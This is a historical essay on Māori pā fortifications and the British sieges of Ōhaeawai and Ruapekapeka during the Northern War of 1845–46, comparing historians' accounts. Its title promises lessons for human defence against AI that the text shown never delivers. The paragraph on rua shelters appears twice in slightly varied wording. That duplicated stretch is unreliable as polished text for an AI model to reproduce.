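# Māori military adaptation in the New Zealand Wars, and what it suggests for human defence against AI

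## Māori, muskets and the British before 1845

The New Zealand Wars were a series of campaigns, nearly all in the North Island, in which British soldiers, colonial troops and Māori allies of the Crown fought other Māori over land and who should govern the country. The first broke out in 1845, five years after Britain annexed New Zealand, and historians usually date their end to 1872. Māori fighters built forts with trenches and earth-roofed shelters that survived heavy shelling, and repelled several British assaults from them, but they lost the wars and much of their land.

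The limits of the list are open to argument. The Department of Conservation's *Fortifications of the New Zealand Wars* (2016) begins with a clash at Wairau, in the South Island, in 1843. Cliff Simons, in *Soldiers, Scouts & Spies*, notes that some historians carry on to the events at Parihaka in 1881, or even to the arrest of Rua Kēnana in 1916. The main campaigns were these:

| Years | War | District and main opponents of the Crown |
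|---|---|---|
| 1845–46 | Northern War | Bay of Islands; part of the Ngāpuhi tribe |
| 1846 | Wellington | Hutt Valley and Porirua; Te Rangihaeata of Ngāti Toa and his allies |
| 1847 | Whanganui | Lower Whanganui River; upriver Māori |
| 1860–61 | First Taranaki War | Waitara; Te Āti Awa and allies |
| 1863–64 | Waikato War | The Kīngitanga, the Māori King movement founded in 1858 |
| 1863–66 | Second Taranaki War | Taranaki tribes, many of them followers of the new Pai Mārire religion |
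| 1864 | Tauranga campaign | Ngāi Te Rangi and allies |
| 1865–66 | East Coast and Bay of Plenty | Pai Mārire followers |
| 1868–69 | Tītokowaru's war | South Taranaki |
| 1868–72 | Te Kooti's war | East Coast, Urewera and the central North Island |

Up to 1864 the typical battle was a British attack on a Māori fort. Later the fighting became more scattered and irregular. Most of the imperial troops (British Army regiments) had left by the end of 1866. Colonial troops under the New Zealand government took over, alongside kūpapa, Māori who fought on the government side for reasons that differed from group to group.

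Much of the detail about these battles comes from James Cowan, a journalist who grew up on a farm near the Ōrākau battlefield. For his government-funded *The New Zealand Wars* (1922–23), he walked the sites and interviewed elderly veterans from both sides. Simons still values the detail enormously but finds little analysis of causes and a romantic view in which old enemies had forgiven everything. James Belich overturned that picture in 1986 with *The New Zealand Wars and the Victorian Interpretation of Racial Conflict*. He argued that Māori had a strategy, that their new forts and a command spanning several tribes were central to it, and that they came much closer to winning than earlier writers had allowed.

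Belich's book became the new orthodoxy, and his critics have mostly disputed its larger claims. Two of them, Simons and the military historian Christopher Pugsley, reject the idea that Māori forts were the model for the trenches of the First World War. Simons also wrote in response to a radio host who had claimed that Māori never lost a battle, when they lost many.

### Fighters who grew the food

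A Māori person in the early nineteenth century belonged to an iwi, or tribe, but usually lived and fought with a hapū, a smaller kin group within it. Rangatira, the chiefs, led more by standing and persuasion than by command. Charles Darwin, who visited in 1835, wrote that a chief could not send one party here and another there because every man fought as he pleased (reprinted in Elsdon Best's *The Pa Maori*). Darwin may have overstated this, given what some chiefs organised in those years, but hapū certainly acted independently. In 1830, for example, northern and southern Ngāpuhi fought each other over an exchange of insults between young women.

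NZHistory, a public history website, describes war as part of the Māori political system and an accepted response to an offence. It was based on utu, the principle that an injury or a gift calls for an equal return. Kinship could restrain the violence. According to Basil Keane's *Musket wars* (2012), two Ngāpuhi factions that had access to muskets fought each other with traditional weapons instead in 1819, to limit deaths among relatives.

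Māori men both fought and grew food. Only men could perform the rituals required for growing kūmara (sweet potato), so they had to be at home for it and war parties went out in summer. Women and slaves could grow the introduced potato, and war parties could carry it, which loosened this constraint but did not remove it. Simons counts the need to plant, harvest, hunt and fish among the main handicaps of Māori forces in the wars with Britain, whose full-time soldiers could campaign in any season.

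### The pā before firearms

A pā was a fortified place, at first usually a defended settlement. McBride (2024), in *A spatio-temporal investigation of pā in the Middle Waikato Basin*, cites a proposed starting date between 1500 and 1550, but warns that direct dating evidence is limited. Stockley (2020), in *The Musket Wars*, puts the number of pā nationwide at more than 5,000. Builders chose hilltops, cliffs, river bends or swamp edges, cut the slope into terraces and ditches, and ringed the site with timber palisades. Defenders stood on raised platforms behind the fence, throwing down stones and stabbing with spears six metres long or more.

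All this worked because Māori had almost no missile weapons. Tuta Nihoniho, an East Coast Māori whose notes Best used, reckoned that a man could stand a hundred feet from a besieged pā and be perfectly safe, and a defender on his platform was just as safe from the man below. Attackers had to starve the garrison, foul its water, burn or pull down the fence, rush it in a mass, or get in by a trick. They sometimes dug a ditch up to the palisade to set fire to it, so Māori knew the idea of approaching a fort under cover long before British engineers tried it.

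### The Musket Wars

European whalers and traders brought the first muskets, which initially gave their owners little advantage. At Moremonui in 1807 or 1808, a Ngāti Whātua war party ambushed about 500 Ngāpuhi on a beach and overwhelmed them with hand weapons while the Ngāpuhi musketeers struggled to reload. Hongi Hika, who escaped, concluded that muskets had to be used in greater numbers and with more skill. He travelled to England in 1820 and collected muskets in Sydney on the way home (300, according to Stockley). From 1821 he led raids across the upper North Island against people who had few or no guns. His captives grew crops to trade for more muskets, which he used to take more captives.

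Other tribes had to arm or move. Keane reports that in 1820 a single musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to fifteen pigs, so a hapū had to devote much of its labour to paying for guns. The guns were usually poor. *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997) shows that cheap trade guns, not surplus army muskets, filled most Māori armouries, and argues that traders liked selling bad guns because the buyers soon came back. The number of muskets still rose fast. Observers from a British ship estimated that Ngāpuhi had 500 at the Bay of Islands in 1820; six years later a missionary wrote of many thousands there and at the Thames. By the 1830s well-armed tribes were fighting each other on roughly equal terms, and the great raids gradually ended.

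Nobody counted the dead in the Musket Wars. Keane and Bentley both estimate about 20,000, though Keane's figure includes indirect deaths, and Stockley's estimate goes as high as 40,000. Historians also disagree about whether muskets were to blame. Angela Ballara regards the wars as customary conflicts that would have happened anyway, and she and Belich attribute more of the deaths to the potato, which fed long expeditions, than to the musket.

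The musket, though, made the old pā very vulnerable. It was accurate to only 50 to 100 metres, but that was far beyond the range of any spear. Stockley quotes a warrior who said that men on the fighting platforms were "shot down like pigeons". Gaps that defenders had left for spears now let bullets in, and a rounded outline made it hard to aim many guns at one attacking group. Hilltop sites were also a weakness, because the slopes gave attackers cover on the way up. The archaeologist Simon Holdaway told Puke Ariki, the Taranaki museum, that the early attacks were extremely one-sided. As early as 1820 a chief at Kaipara told the missionary Samuel Marsden that his hilltop pā no longer protected his people, and showed him where enemies had fired into it from beyond spear range.

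### What changed before 1845, and how firmly the evidence dates it

Most elements of the gunfighter pā, a pā designed for muskets and artillery, existed while Māori were still fighting only each other. Before the first war with Britain, Darwin described pā on level ground, relying on the missionary William Williams. They had a double stockade set in a zigzag, so that defenders could shoot along every stretch of fence, and an earth bank inside from which men fired under cover. Visitors from the French frigate *Venus*, in New Zealand between 1836 and 1839, saw a pā at Kawakawa with covered trenches behind the stockade and projecting angles that protected the walls between them. Bentley also lists light outer fences, firing trenches and loopholes among the features that spread in the 1830s.

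The move to flat ground was uneven, although Darwin thought that Māori now always built there. In 1834 a doctor described a hilltop pā at Te Puna with old-style circles of fence, half out of repair. In 1840 an American expedition found Pōmare's people in the Bay of Islands still living on high ground, in some 300 huts.

Protection against artillery is harder to date, but Māori had seen earth stop cannon shot by 1832. They bought ship's guns and used them on one another; Bentley counts about seventy in the hands of thirty-four chiefs by 1840. In 1832 some 1,600 Waikato warriors besieged about 250 Te Āti Awa and eleven Europeans who lived with them at Ngāmotu, in Taranaki. The defenders had three ship's guns. The Waikato men built musket towers of timber and of clay mixed with fern, which the guns could not harm, and dug trenches close to the fence, where the shot could not reach them. They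 lost heavily only when they came into the open for their final assaults, with 350 dead by Bentley's count and about 400 by Simons's.

Bentley goes further and argues that these guns drove the redesign of pā. Bentley infers this from geography, since the redesign continued longest where the guns were most common, in the Bay of Islands and the Bay of Plenty. But muskets alone gave builders enough reason to dig, and the guns' poor performance also weakens the argument. When the Ngāpuhi chief Tītore bombarded Ōtūmoetai pā at Tauranga in 1832, his short naval guns were inaccurate, slow and too light to smash hardwood posts.

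The rua, a pit shelter roofed with timber and earth against shellfire, is the most doubtful case. Simons dates covered shelters and some underground hiding places to the Musket Wars. Nihoniho's account links the deep-roofed chambers to attackers' gunfire and Europeans' cannon, and mentions similar, much earlier pits dug for warmth. The *Venus* report describes covered trenches but no chamber that could stop a shell. The most likely reading, and I think the only one the dates allow, is that builders had the parts before 1845 and combined them to protect against shellfire when British guns arrived.

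The rua, a pit shelter roofed with timber and earth against shellfire, is the most doubtful case. Simons dates covered shelters and some underground hiding places to the Musket Wars. Nihoniho's notes link the deeply covered chambers to attackers' gunfire and European cannon, and mention that people dug similar pits for warmth much earlier. The *Venus* report describes covered trenches but no chamber that could stop a shell. Builders probably had the parts before 1845 and combined them to withstand shellfire once British guns arrived. Archaeology has not settled the matter. When roadworks at Tauranga exposed a trench, a Ngāi Te Rangi elder told the Bay of Plenty Times that he suspected it dated from the Musket Wars, while ASHA, a society of historical archaeologists, linked a trench there and its musket balls only to battle sites from the 1830s to the 1860s.

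### The Treaty of Waitangi and the quarrel over authority

On 6 February 1840, at Waitangi in the Bay of Islands, Captain William Hobson signed a treaty with rangatira (chiefs) on behalf of Queen Victoria. Its English and Māori texts differ. In the English text, the chiefs ceded their sovereignty to the Queen and kept possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. In the Māori text, which the missionary Henry Williams and his son translated overnight from the English draft, they gave her kāwanatanga (governorship, a word built on "governor") and kept tino rangatiratanga, the full authority of chiefs, over their lands, villages and treasures. Of the roughly 500 chiefs who signed during 1840, nearly all signed the Māori text.

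A rangatira could therefore accept a governor who would control the settlers and still expect to rule his own people. British officials believed the Queen now ruled everyone. Chiefs also had local reasons for their choices. Stockley writes that Te Rauparaha of Ngāti Toa signed because he believed the treaty would secure the land he had conquered. Ngāti Whātua offered Hobson the site of Auckland partly to put settlers between themselves and Ngāpuhi. Te Wherowhero of Waikato, later the first Māori King, refused to sign.

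The disagreement turned violent over land. The New Zealand Company, a private colonising firm, claimed to have bought large areas, but Māori and a government commission disputed the purchases. The Musket Wars had also left several groups with claims to the same ground. At Wairau in 1843, an attempt to enforce one of the company's claims against Ngāti Toa ended in bloodshed. In the Bay of Islands, Ngāpuhi grievances were mainly about authority, but also about the trade they lost when the capital moved to Auckland.

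### How the British attacked a fort

British officers expected to break a fort open with artillery and then send in infantry. Each weapon did something different to an earthwork:

- The smoothbore gun fired a solid iron ball on a nearly flat path. Heavy balls could smash timber, but an earth bank swallowed them, and they passed over men below ground level.
- The howitzer, a shorter gun, lobbed a hollow shell full of powder that a fuse set off. It could drop fire behind a bank and kill men in an open trench, if the gunners judged the fuse correctly.
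- The mortar, shorter still, threw its shell high so that it fell steeply. This made it the best weapon against trenches, though it was hard to aim, and a thick enough roof of logs and earth could stop the smaller shells.
- The rocket was light to carry and could start fires or frighten a garrison, but it flew erratically and hardly damaged earth.
- The Armstrong gun, which reached New Zealand in the early 1860s, had a rifled barrel that spun a long shell and made it accurate at far greater distances. It wrecked fences and parapets more efficiently, but its flat path left the old difficulty of hitting men underground.

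The storming party was meant to finish the attack by running at the breach with bayonets. It had a few hundred men, some carrying axes or ladders. A man loaded like that might need half a minute to cover the last hundred metres. According to Stockley, Europe's best soldiers reloaded in fifteen to twenty seconds, so a practised defender could fire about twice in that time. He could fire more often with a tūpara, the double-barrelled shotgun that Māori favoured, or with women and children behind him loading spare guns. Any fence still standing gave defenders time for more shots by holding the attackers in front of their guns. David Gaimster of the Auckland Museum recounts that at Ōhaeawai in 1845, the British commander shelled the pā for a week and then sent in 250 men while its defences were still largely intact.

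## The siege of Ōhaeawai, 1845

The Northern War broke out in March 1845 at Kororāreka, the Bay of Islands port now called Russell. Hōne Heke, a Ngāpuhi rangatira, had repeatedly attacked the flagstaff on Maiki Hill above the town, which NZHistory describes as a symbol of British authority. The attacks grew out of a quarrel over who now governed Ngāpuhi. On 11 March Heke and Te Ruki Kawiti, the elderly leader of the Ngāti Hine hapū, captured the town, and their men sacked it after the garrison fled. Other Ngāpuhi opposed them, including Heke's rival Tāmati Wāka Nene, who brought three or four hundred men to fight beside the British. According to Tawai Kawiti (1956), writing in the magazine *Te Ao Hou*, Nene did not enjoy the fighting because he was a Christian and was fighting his own relatives.

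In May a British column marched inland to Puketutu, beside Lake Ōmāpere, where Heke had an unfinished pā. The troops fired twelve rockets at it without effect. Kawiti attacked them in the open with about 300 men, but bayonet charges drove him back. The British withdrew after losing 14 dead. Cowan put the Māori dead at 30 or more, including one of Kawiti's sons.

Heke could not fight at Ōhaeawai because he had been severely wounded by a gunshot to the thigh on 12 June, while fighting Nene's men. His people carried him to Tautoro, about 22 kilometres from Ōhaeawai. Tawai Kawiti says Heke was wounded at Ōhaeawai itself, but Cowan dates the wound to 12 June, before the siege, and Te Ara's *Origins of the wars* places it in the earlier fight at Te Ahuahu. Kawiti led the defence of Ōhaeawai with Pene Taui, the local rangatira of Ngāti Rangi.

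### The parts of the pā and what each was for

Kawiti had wanted to fight in his own district, but Pene Taui insisted on using his own pā. The enlarged fort was an oblong about 95 metres long and a little under 40 metres across. Its one serious weakness was that a hill called Puketapu, about 500 metres away and 90 metres higher, overlooked its interior.

The pekerangi, or outer fence, was three to four and a half metres high. Builders sank stout posts at short intervals, filled the spaces with saplings and split timber, and lashed it all to cross-rails with bush vines. They left the saplings hanging just short of the ground so that defenders could fire through the gap. Then they covered the timber with a thick layer of green flax leaves, from about 30 centimetres above the ground to around three metres. Heke's people had used the same padding at Puketutu in May.

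The flax deadened musket balls and hid the defences behind it. NZHistory's *Plan of Ōhaeawai pa* notes that the British had plenty of intelligence before Puketutu, but that their new commander, Lieutenant-Colonel Henry Despard, knew little about the defences at Ōhaeawai and could not see past the matting. His gunners therefore had trouble judging whether their shot had broken anything important. The pekerangi also held up a storming party within a few steps of the defenders' guns.

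The main fence, the kiri-tangata or "warrior's skin", stood less than a metre behind the pekerangi. Many of its timbers were whole trunks of pūriri, a very hard native wood, 30 to 38 centimetres thick and set close together. It was built to withstand cannonballs, and men with axes and ropes. Sources differ on how deep the trunks went. Despard, in a dispatch written on 12 July 1845 while his men were pulling the pā down, gave the depth as about 90 centimetres, and Cowan gave it as about a metre and a half. Atareiria Heihei of Heritage New Zealand told the NZ Herald that the trunks went down almost two metres and stood five metres above ground. At ground level the builders cut a V-shaped notch out of each pair of neighbouring trunks, so that a man could fire his musket through it and under the foot of the pekerangi without showing himself.

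Warriors fired from a trench one and a half to two metres deep, just inside the main fence. According to NZHistory's *Hōne Heke's pā at Ōhaeawai*, they loaded on the trench floor, then climbed onto a step cut into the trench and rested their guns on the ground to fire, which steadied their aim. Cannonballs on a flat path passed over their heads.

Shells bursting in the trench were a greater danger, so the builders left earth walls, called traverses, across it every two metres or less, each with a passage beside it wide enough for one man. A shell could then hurt only the people in one short bay, and a gun firing along the line of the trench could not sweep it. Rihara Kou, who was about twelve when he fought there, told Cowan that the defenders could travel right round the pā in the trench, winding in and out. Along part of the front, the builders heaped the spoil against a third fence behind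 the trench, forming a bank to protect the interior from shot.

To counter bayonet charges, the fences jutted out on every side and at two of the corners, which let defenders shoot along the face of the fence. Soldiers attacking one stretch of it would come under fire from the side as well as the front. The garrison also mounted four old ship's guns, the largest of them two 9-pounders. Some of the guns had come from the Bay of Islands on bullock drays.

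People lived underground in rua, which were usually nearly two metres deep. The largest measured about nine metres by six. Heavy timbers, branches and earth covered them as protection against howitzer and mortar shells. They were dry in midwinter, while the British lay in leaking tents. Women cooked in them, made cartridges and, in Tawai Kawiti's account, loaded guns for the men in the trenches. The shelters held large stores of food, and Despard wrote that he found more potatoes there than he could have imagined.

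Cowan credits Kawiti with the design. Pene Taui had strengthened his pā after the fighting at Kororāreka. After Puketutu, Kawiti marked out new lines that more than doubled its size, then oversaw the hauling and setting of the timber. Tawai Kawiti gives more credit to Pene Taui, saying that Te Ruki Kawiti left Ōhaeawai wanting to show that he could build a pā as good as Pene Taui's. Despard felt sure that a European had directed the work, but he offered no evidence, and European visitors had described zigzag stockades and covered trenches in the region years before.

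The new work took at most six and a half weeks, the time between the battle at Puketutu on 8 May and the arrival of the British on 23 June. No one recorded how many people did it, but Cowan's measurements allow a rough estimate of the work. A perimeter of some 260 metres would need several hundred large trunks for the main fence alone, some of them six metres long. The trench would mean digging out around 500 cubic metres of earth, not counting the rua. Part of this already existed in Pene Taui's original fort, and the forest was close by, but it was still a heavy demand on a few hapū, who also had to feed themselves and fight Nene's men.

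### A week of shelling

Despard had arrived from Sydney in June with reinforcements. Counts of his force vary with who is included. Cowan gives 596 men in the column, Auckland Museum gives 615, and Despard himself gave no more than 490 soldiers. These counts exclude Nene's warriors. The garrison was much smaller, though its size changed from day to day as men walked between the pā and Kaikohe, eight or nine kilometres behind it. Māori told Cowan that no more than a hundred were inside on the day of the assault.

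At eight in the morning on 24 June, the British opened fire with four light guns, two 6-pounders and two 12-pounder carronades (short naval guns). They fired for most of the day with little effect. Over the next few days the gunners built new batteries, one within about 90 metres of the stockade, but their fire still had no real effect. Only the British were taking casualties. Part of the problem was the gun carriages, which Despard complained were so defective that they often overturned when the guns were fired. The garrison repaired any damage at night.

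The artillerymen then tried gas. A sergeant of the 58th Regiment later described how two old soldiers helped fill empty shell cases with a poisonous substance meant to leave the defenders senseless. These "stench-balls" had no noticeable effect, and nobody now knows what was in them or how many the mortars threw.

Despard also asked the warship *Hazard* for one of its 32-pounder guns. Men dragged it 24 kilometres over terrible roads, and on 30 June they built a platform for it on the lower slope of Puketapu. The gun opened fire at about ten the next morning, with only 26 shot.

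While everyone was watching the big gun, a party from the pā came through the forest behind the hill. They drove Nene's people and a small guard off the summit, shot one soldier and carried away Nene's British flag. Major Cyprian Bridge and the 58th retook the hill. Soon afterwards the defenders raised the captured flag inside the pā, below a Māori garment they were using as their own flag. Despard decided to storm the pā that afternoon.

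Accounts differ on why Despard ordered the assault. In *Despatches from Colonel Despard, to Governor Fitzroy*, he wrote that the raid had shown the need for an immediate decision, and that he expected the heavy shot to loosen the stockade enough for men to cut and pull it down. Cowan says he was furious about the flag. The University of Waikato's *Battle of Ōhaeawai* says he saw the raid as an act of desperation. Tawai Kawiti says the defenders wanted him to charge, which is plausible, but nothing from the time confirms it. Despard would hardly have admitted losing his temper in a report to the governor, but the reasons he gave were real. He had almost no heavy shot left, and the raid had just shown that his batteries were exposed.

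Others on the British side saw that the plan was bad. John Webster, a settler fighting alongside Nene, wrote that he went with Nene and another settler, Frederick Maning, to warn Despard that an attack without a breach would fail and many men would die. Despard asked what civilians knew about it. Nene made a remark in Māori, and Despard ordered the reluctant interpreter to translate it. The interpreter told him that the chief thought him "a very stupid person". Nene also offered to feint against the back of the pā, and Despard refused that too.

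### The assault

Under Despard's written orders, 22 men were to go in first, followed by 80 grenadiers under Major Macpherson with seamen and 30 pioneers from the Auckland militia, and then another hundred men under Bridge. Lieutenant-Colonel Hulme was to follow with a hundred more as soon as anyone got inside. The seamen and pioneers were to carry the axes, ropes and ladders. The target was the north-west corner of the pā, where defenders could fire along the fence from projections on both sides.

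The storming parties formed up in four close ranks in a hollow less than a hundred metres from the fence. They waited half an hour, and at about half past three the bugle sounded the advance. William Free, a corporal in the 58th, told Cowan that the men had received no explanation of the plan and charged in full packs. Most of the garrison held their fire until the soldiers were about 20 metres away. Then the whole front of the stockade "flashed fire", as Free put it, from the foot of the fence and loopholes higher up. One of the ship's guns, loaded with a bullock chain, fired into the men at close range.

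Free could not see a single Māori. Soldiers stabbed through the fence and tore at it with their hands, and sailors hacked at the lashings with cutlasses. Only one ladder had come up, and the sailor who climbed it died at once. Lieutenant Phillpotts of the *Hazard* got over a loosened section of the pekerangi and died between the two fences. Nobody got through the main fence. The charge frightened some defenders, who ran to the back of the pā but returned when they saw the stockade hold. Free thought that he spent about two and a half minutes at the fence, and that five to seven minutes passed between the order to charge and his return to the hollow. Several men died while carrying the wounded away.

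Free was over ninety when he told this story, but his account of the fighting fits what Despard wrote the next day. Free also remembered seeing Captain Grant's body with flesh cut away, and Cowan presumed that Ngāpuhi had eaten the flesh as a battlefield rite. But Despard wrote, in the letter reporting that the body had been found, that it was not mutilated.

Despard's casualty return, which also covers the morning's raid, adds up to 36 killed and 71 wounded, and notes that four men had since died. Lieutenant Beattie, listed as wounded, also died, which brings the dead to 41, the number given in Te Ara's *Pa near Ohaeawai*. Other counts range from 40 to 47 killed and from 70 to 73 wounded. Despard estimated that a third of the attackers had fallen, while the Department of Conservation's site catalogue puts the storming party at 220 and its casualties at half that. The defenders' losses were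 never established. Cowan thought no more than ten were killed in the whole siege, and the British found two bodies in the pā.

Despard blamed the men who had thrown away or left behind the axes, ropes and ladders. Cowan doubted that the tools would have made a difference, and the layout of the pā supports him. A ladder against the pekerangi, the outer fence, would have led down into a gap less than a metre wide, in front of the loopholes. Axes could have opened this fence, as cutlasses did in one place, but the pūriri trunks behind it would have taken far longer to cut, with the defenders firing from a few feet away. Anyone who got past the trunks would have dropped into a trench divided by traverses, among defenders firing from shelters.

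### Who won?

The next day, 2 July, Despard ordered a retreat to the mission station at Waimate, but he stayed after the chiefs on his side objected, especially to leaving the dead unburied. The garrison let missionaries collect the bodies on 3 July. More ammunition arrived, and on 10 July the shelling resumed in earnest. The garrison slipped away that night, leaving its four guns and a large store of potatoes.

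Belich treats the garrison's departure as a choice, after which Despard occupied an abandoned fort. Matthew Wright, in *Two Peoples, One Land*, argues that Despard had learned from his failure and relied on bombardment, and that Kawiti's men were "blown out of the pa". Chris Hilliard's review of the book, *Wrighting it*, explains that Wright thinks Kawiti more or less admitted this later. The evidence is a speech that Cowan reported in the 1920s, and Hilliard would not want to rely on it. The speech reached print so long after the event that it is weak evidence of why the garrison left.

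Despard's dispatches support Wright's case better than the speech does. In them, Despard reports that once the guns were high on the hill, about 320 metres away, plunging fire got into the shelters and he could "seriously molest" the people there. The timing also fits, since the garrison left within a day of the renewed shelling. The abandoned guns and food might also suggest haste, although iron cannon would have been hard to haul through the forest at night. However, Despard had good reason to present the empty pā as his own achievement, and on 11 July he differed from Wright in attributing the retreat to fear of another assault.

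Other evidence suggests that the garrison was not forced out. Cowan says that Māori normally abandoned a fighting pā once blood had been spilt inside it, and that neither the missionaries nor Nene's people were surprised to find Ōhaeawai empty. But the garrison stayed for ten days after the assault, so custom alone does not explain when they left. Their low losses are stronger evidence, because the discovery of only two bodies in the ruins does not suggest that the pā had become impossible to hold. On 16 July, Despard marched against the pā of Haratua, one of Heke's allies, and its garrison left as he approached, before he had bombarded it. Māori built these forts to fight from for a time, and could abandon one without having lost a battle.

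Kawiti's people probably left because they had little reason to stay, and the heavier shelling probably determined when they went. They left in good order and nobody followed them, so "blown out" overstates the effect of the shelling. Despard reported that he could not pursue them in winter without supplies, and on 14 July, after burning the pā, he marched his men back to Waimate. The garrison withdrew towards Kaikohe and Tautoro and prepared to fight again there.

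Whether that counts as a British success depends on what each side wanted. Despard gained a burnt fort on ground he could not stay to hold. Tawai Kawiti writes that Māori judged a battle more by the chiefs killed or captured than by the number of dead. The British had taken neither Kawiti nor Pene Taui. According to the same account, Heke began to talk of peace while recovering from his wound, and Kawiti scolded him for wanting to stop while they were still in the shallows, before they had caught the fish of the deep. Governor FitzRoy's terms included the surrender of land. Kawiti replied, "You shall not have my land," and began building another pā in the hills to the south.

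## The siege of Ruapekapeka, 1845–46

Kawiti's new pā stood on a forested ridge about 300 metres above sea level, a few miles from his home at Waiomio. People called it Te Ruapekapeka, "the bats' nest", after its underground shelters. Edward Meurant, an interpreter with the British, noted in early August 1845 that Kawiti had started a new position, and in November a missionary wrote that the work was continuing. *British Logistics in the New Zealand Wars, 1845-66* (Taylor, 2004) dates the construction from August to early December. Kawiti therefore had about four months to build it, compared with six and a half weeks at Ōhaeawai, and he could plan the whole fort to withstand the guns he had just faced.

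Unlike Ōhaeawai, which had been Pene Taui's own village, Ruapekapeka was not anyone's village. The professional body Engineering New Zealand points out that it guarded no border or important route and sheltered no civilians, so the garrison could leave it without regret. On this reading, Kawiti wanted to draw the British into a fight on difficult ground. In RNZ's *Remembering the Battle of Ruapekapeka Pā* (2026), Pita Tipene, who chairs Te Ruapekapeka Trust, gives more practical reasons for choosing the site, which had a wide view, a water supply, a way out at the back and a good line of fire against a charge.

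The Department of Conservation gives the pā's size as 110 metres by 40 to 80 metres, nearly twice the area of Ōhaeawai, and places it across a broad ridge that slopes down to the north, the side from which the British came. The slope gave the defenders their view, but it also let well-placed guns fire over the front fence into the interior, which Taylor considers the fort's basic weakness.

The fences followed the pattern of Ōhaeawai, with pūriri trunks behind a padding of flax. Most of Kawiti's new work was in the ground behind them. Passages joined the front trench to another further back, so a man could fire, go back under cover to reload, and return. Tawai Kawiti compared the rua (underground shelters) to bottle gourds buried with the narrow end up. People climbed down through a small opening into a chamber that held fifteen or twenty. Shell splinters could enter only through the narrow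 neck, and solid earth covered the rest. Tunnels linked some of the shelters. The builders expected a long siege, so they sank a well about five metres into sandstone at the back of the pā.

Two British parties surveyed the pā soon after the battle, one under Captain William Marlow of the Royal Engineers and the other from the warship *Racehorse*. Later drawings and models are based on their surveys. Lieutenant Henry Balneavis of the 58th Regiment, who took part in the siege, called it "a model of engineering" in his journal and thought it the strongest pā ever built in New Zealand. He described passages from which the defenders could fire along the ditch, and a large bank at the rear full of holes for men to live in. Building the pā took a great deal of labour through the spring planting season, and Taylor believes that this effort weakened Māori resistance afterwards.

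### What the British changed

Lord Stanley, the Colonial Secretary, harshly criticised the first two expeditions. The troops had marched in winter, with too little food and very little spare ammunition. Despard already had orders to stop operations until he had reinforcements and better supplies. Animals to pull the loads were the hardest thing to find. The government bought 24 bullocks in Australia, and eleven died on the voyage.

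George Grey, who replaced FitzRoy as governor late in 1845, dealt with a dispute over supplies and payment for the Māori allies. At Ōhaeawai, Nene's people had spent three winter weeks under makeshift shelters for little return, and had then refused to carry the British wounded for less than four blankets a man. Grey met the allied chiefs at Kororāreka on 5 November and promised that the Crown would supply them in future. About 450 of their men joined the new campaign. Grey accompanied it and sometimes overruled Despard.

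In December, Despard set out with about 1,180 soldiers, sailors, marines and Auckland volunteers. The British used warships as floating stores and sent supplies by small boat up the Kawakawa inlet to a pā that a friendly chief, Tāmati Pukututu, had lent them. A smaller depot at Waiomio held the food and ammunition that the troops would need next. Guarding this supply line took about a quarter of Despard's force, and Taylor thinks it would have taken far more without Pukututu's men.

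The move inland was still very slow. The boats could take only 150 men up the inlet at a time, so the force took two weeks, from 7 to 21 December, to assemble at Pukututu's pā. It then took six days to reach the front of Ruapekapeka and four more to bring up the heavy guns. Despard had six drays, a three-horse cart and 34 bullocks, but fifty or sixty men still had to drag each gun up the steep hills, along a track that other men cut through the trees as they went. Kawiti's garrison numbered 400 to 500 by the Department of Conservation's estimate, or about 400 by RNZ's. He never attacked this supply line, although British officers feared that he would. An attack on the boats or the track was probably his best chance of keeping the heavy guns away.

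At Ōhaeawai, the British had only one heavy gun and little shot for it. At Ruapekapeka they had three 32-pounders, an 18-pounder, two 12-pounder howitzers, a 6-pounder, four mortars and two rocket tubes. The defenders had two light cannon and little powder to fire them. A naval gunner soon put the larger cannon out of action with a direct hit.

### Two weeks of fire

The light guns opened fire on 27 December and did little damage, as at Ōhaeawai. The heavy guns joined in on 31 December. One 32-pounder shot cut down the flagstaff and went on through the back fence. According to Major Bridge, most of the garrison had gathered behind that fence for dinner. The slope allowed gunners to reach the rear of the pā.

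Over the next week, the British cut down the trees in front of their guns and moved some of the guns to within 400 metres of the pā, behind stockades. An earth bank that protected the artillery still survives on the ridge. From there the gunners could hit the front, the western side and the rear defences. The British had too few men to surround the pā, and the garrison came out from time to time to skirmish. On 7 January a chief named Hara left the pā under a flag of truce and asked in disgust what more the British wanted, after a month of "roasting them with iron".

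On 10 January the batteries had plenty of ammunition, and all the guns fired together for several hours. The heavy guns broke down the fences while mortars, light guns and rockets swept the interior. An unnamed Māori witness, whose account the historian Lindsay Buick later quoted, compared the vanishing fence to "a bank of fog before the morning breeze". Many mortar shells had failed to explode at Ōhaeawai, where the fuses dated from 1807. At Ruapekapeka, Māori remembered the shells bursting almost as soon as they landed, one after another, so that nobody could rest.

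Few people died inside the pā because the rua protected them. But nothing protected the fences, and without them the garrison could not stop a storming party as the defenders had at Ōhaeawai. Taylor argues from this that historians have paid too much attention to the "artillery-proof" pā and too little to the British guns. He says the artillery failed in July mainly because Despard could not bring up enough heavy shot, and succeeded in January because he had enough.

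### An almost empty pā

Early on Sunday 11 January, Wiremu Turau, a brother of the allied chief Patuone, noticed how quiet the pā had become. A small party of troops climbed in and found almost nobody except Kawiti and a few of his men, whom they seem to have surprised. More troops followed, and defenders who had been outside tried to fight their way back in from the rear. The two sides fought for about four hours around the back of the fort and in the bush beyond, where most of the British casualties occurred. The official return totals 14 killed and 27 wounded. Engineering New Zealand puts the British total at 45 and Māori casualties at about 30, but nobody made a reliable count of Māori losses at the time.

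A popular but weak explanation for the empty pā is that the defenders, many of them Christians, had gone out to pray and did not expect an attack on a Sunday. The British had fought on a Sunday at Ōhaeawai, and their siege of Ruapekapeka had already lasted through two Sundays. When the missionary Richard Davis wrote the story down three days after the attack, he said that the defenders were "smoking and playing". Belich traced the tale to missionaries who wanted to contrast pious rebels with impious troops.

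Ian Wards concluded in his 1968 history that the shelling had convinced the garrison that their cause was hopeless. He relied partly on Kawiti's own statements. Kawiti wrote to Grey on 19 January that he was "filled" with the army's "riches", meaning its artillery, and he always said that troops with only muskets would never have taken the pā. Balneavis gathered that the garrison had also been short of food and water, despite the well.

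Belich thinks the defenders left to draw the British into the forest, where the British could not use their guns. Two British diarists saw large parties slipping into the bush in the days before the pā fell, and the troops suffered most of their losses there. Belich also uses a speech in which Heke, who had recently arrived, told Kawiti it was foolish to stay and be pounded, and they should let the soldiers have the pā and fight them among the vines. But this speech comes from Frederick Maning, the settler who had sided with Nene. He wrote his history of the war years afterwards, in the voice of an old chief, when he knew where the last fight had taken place.

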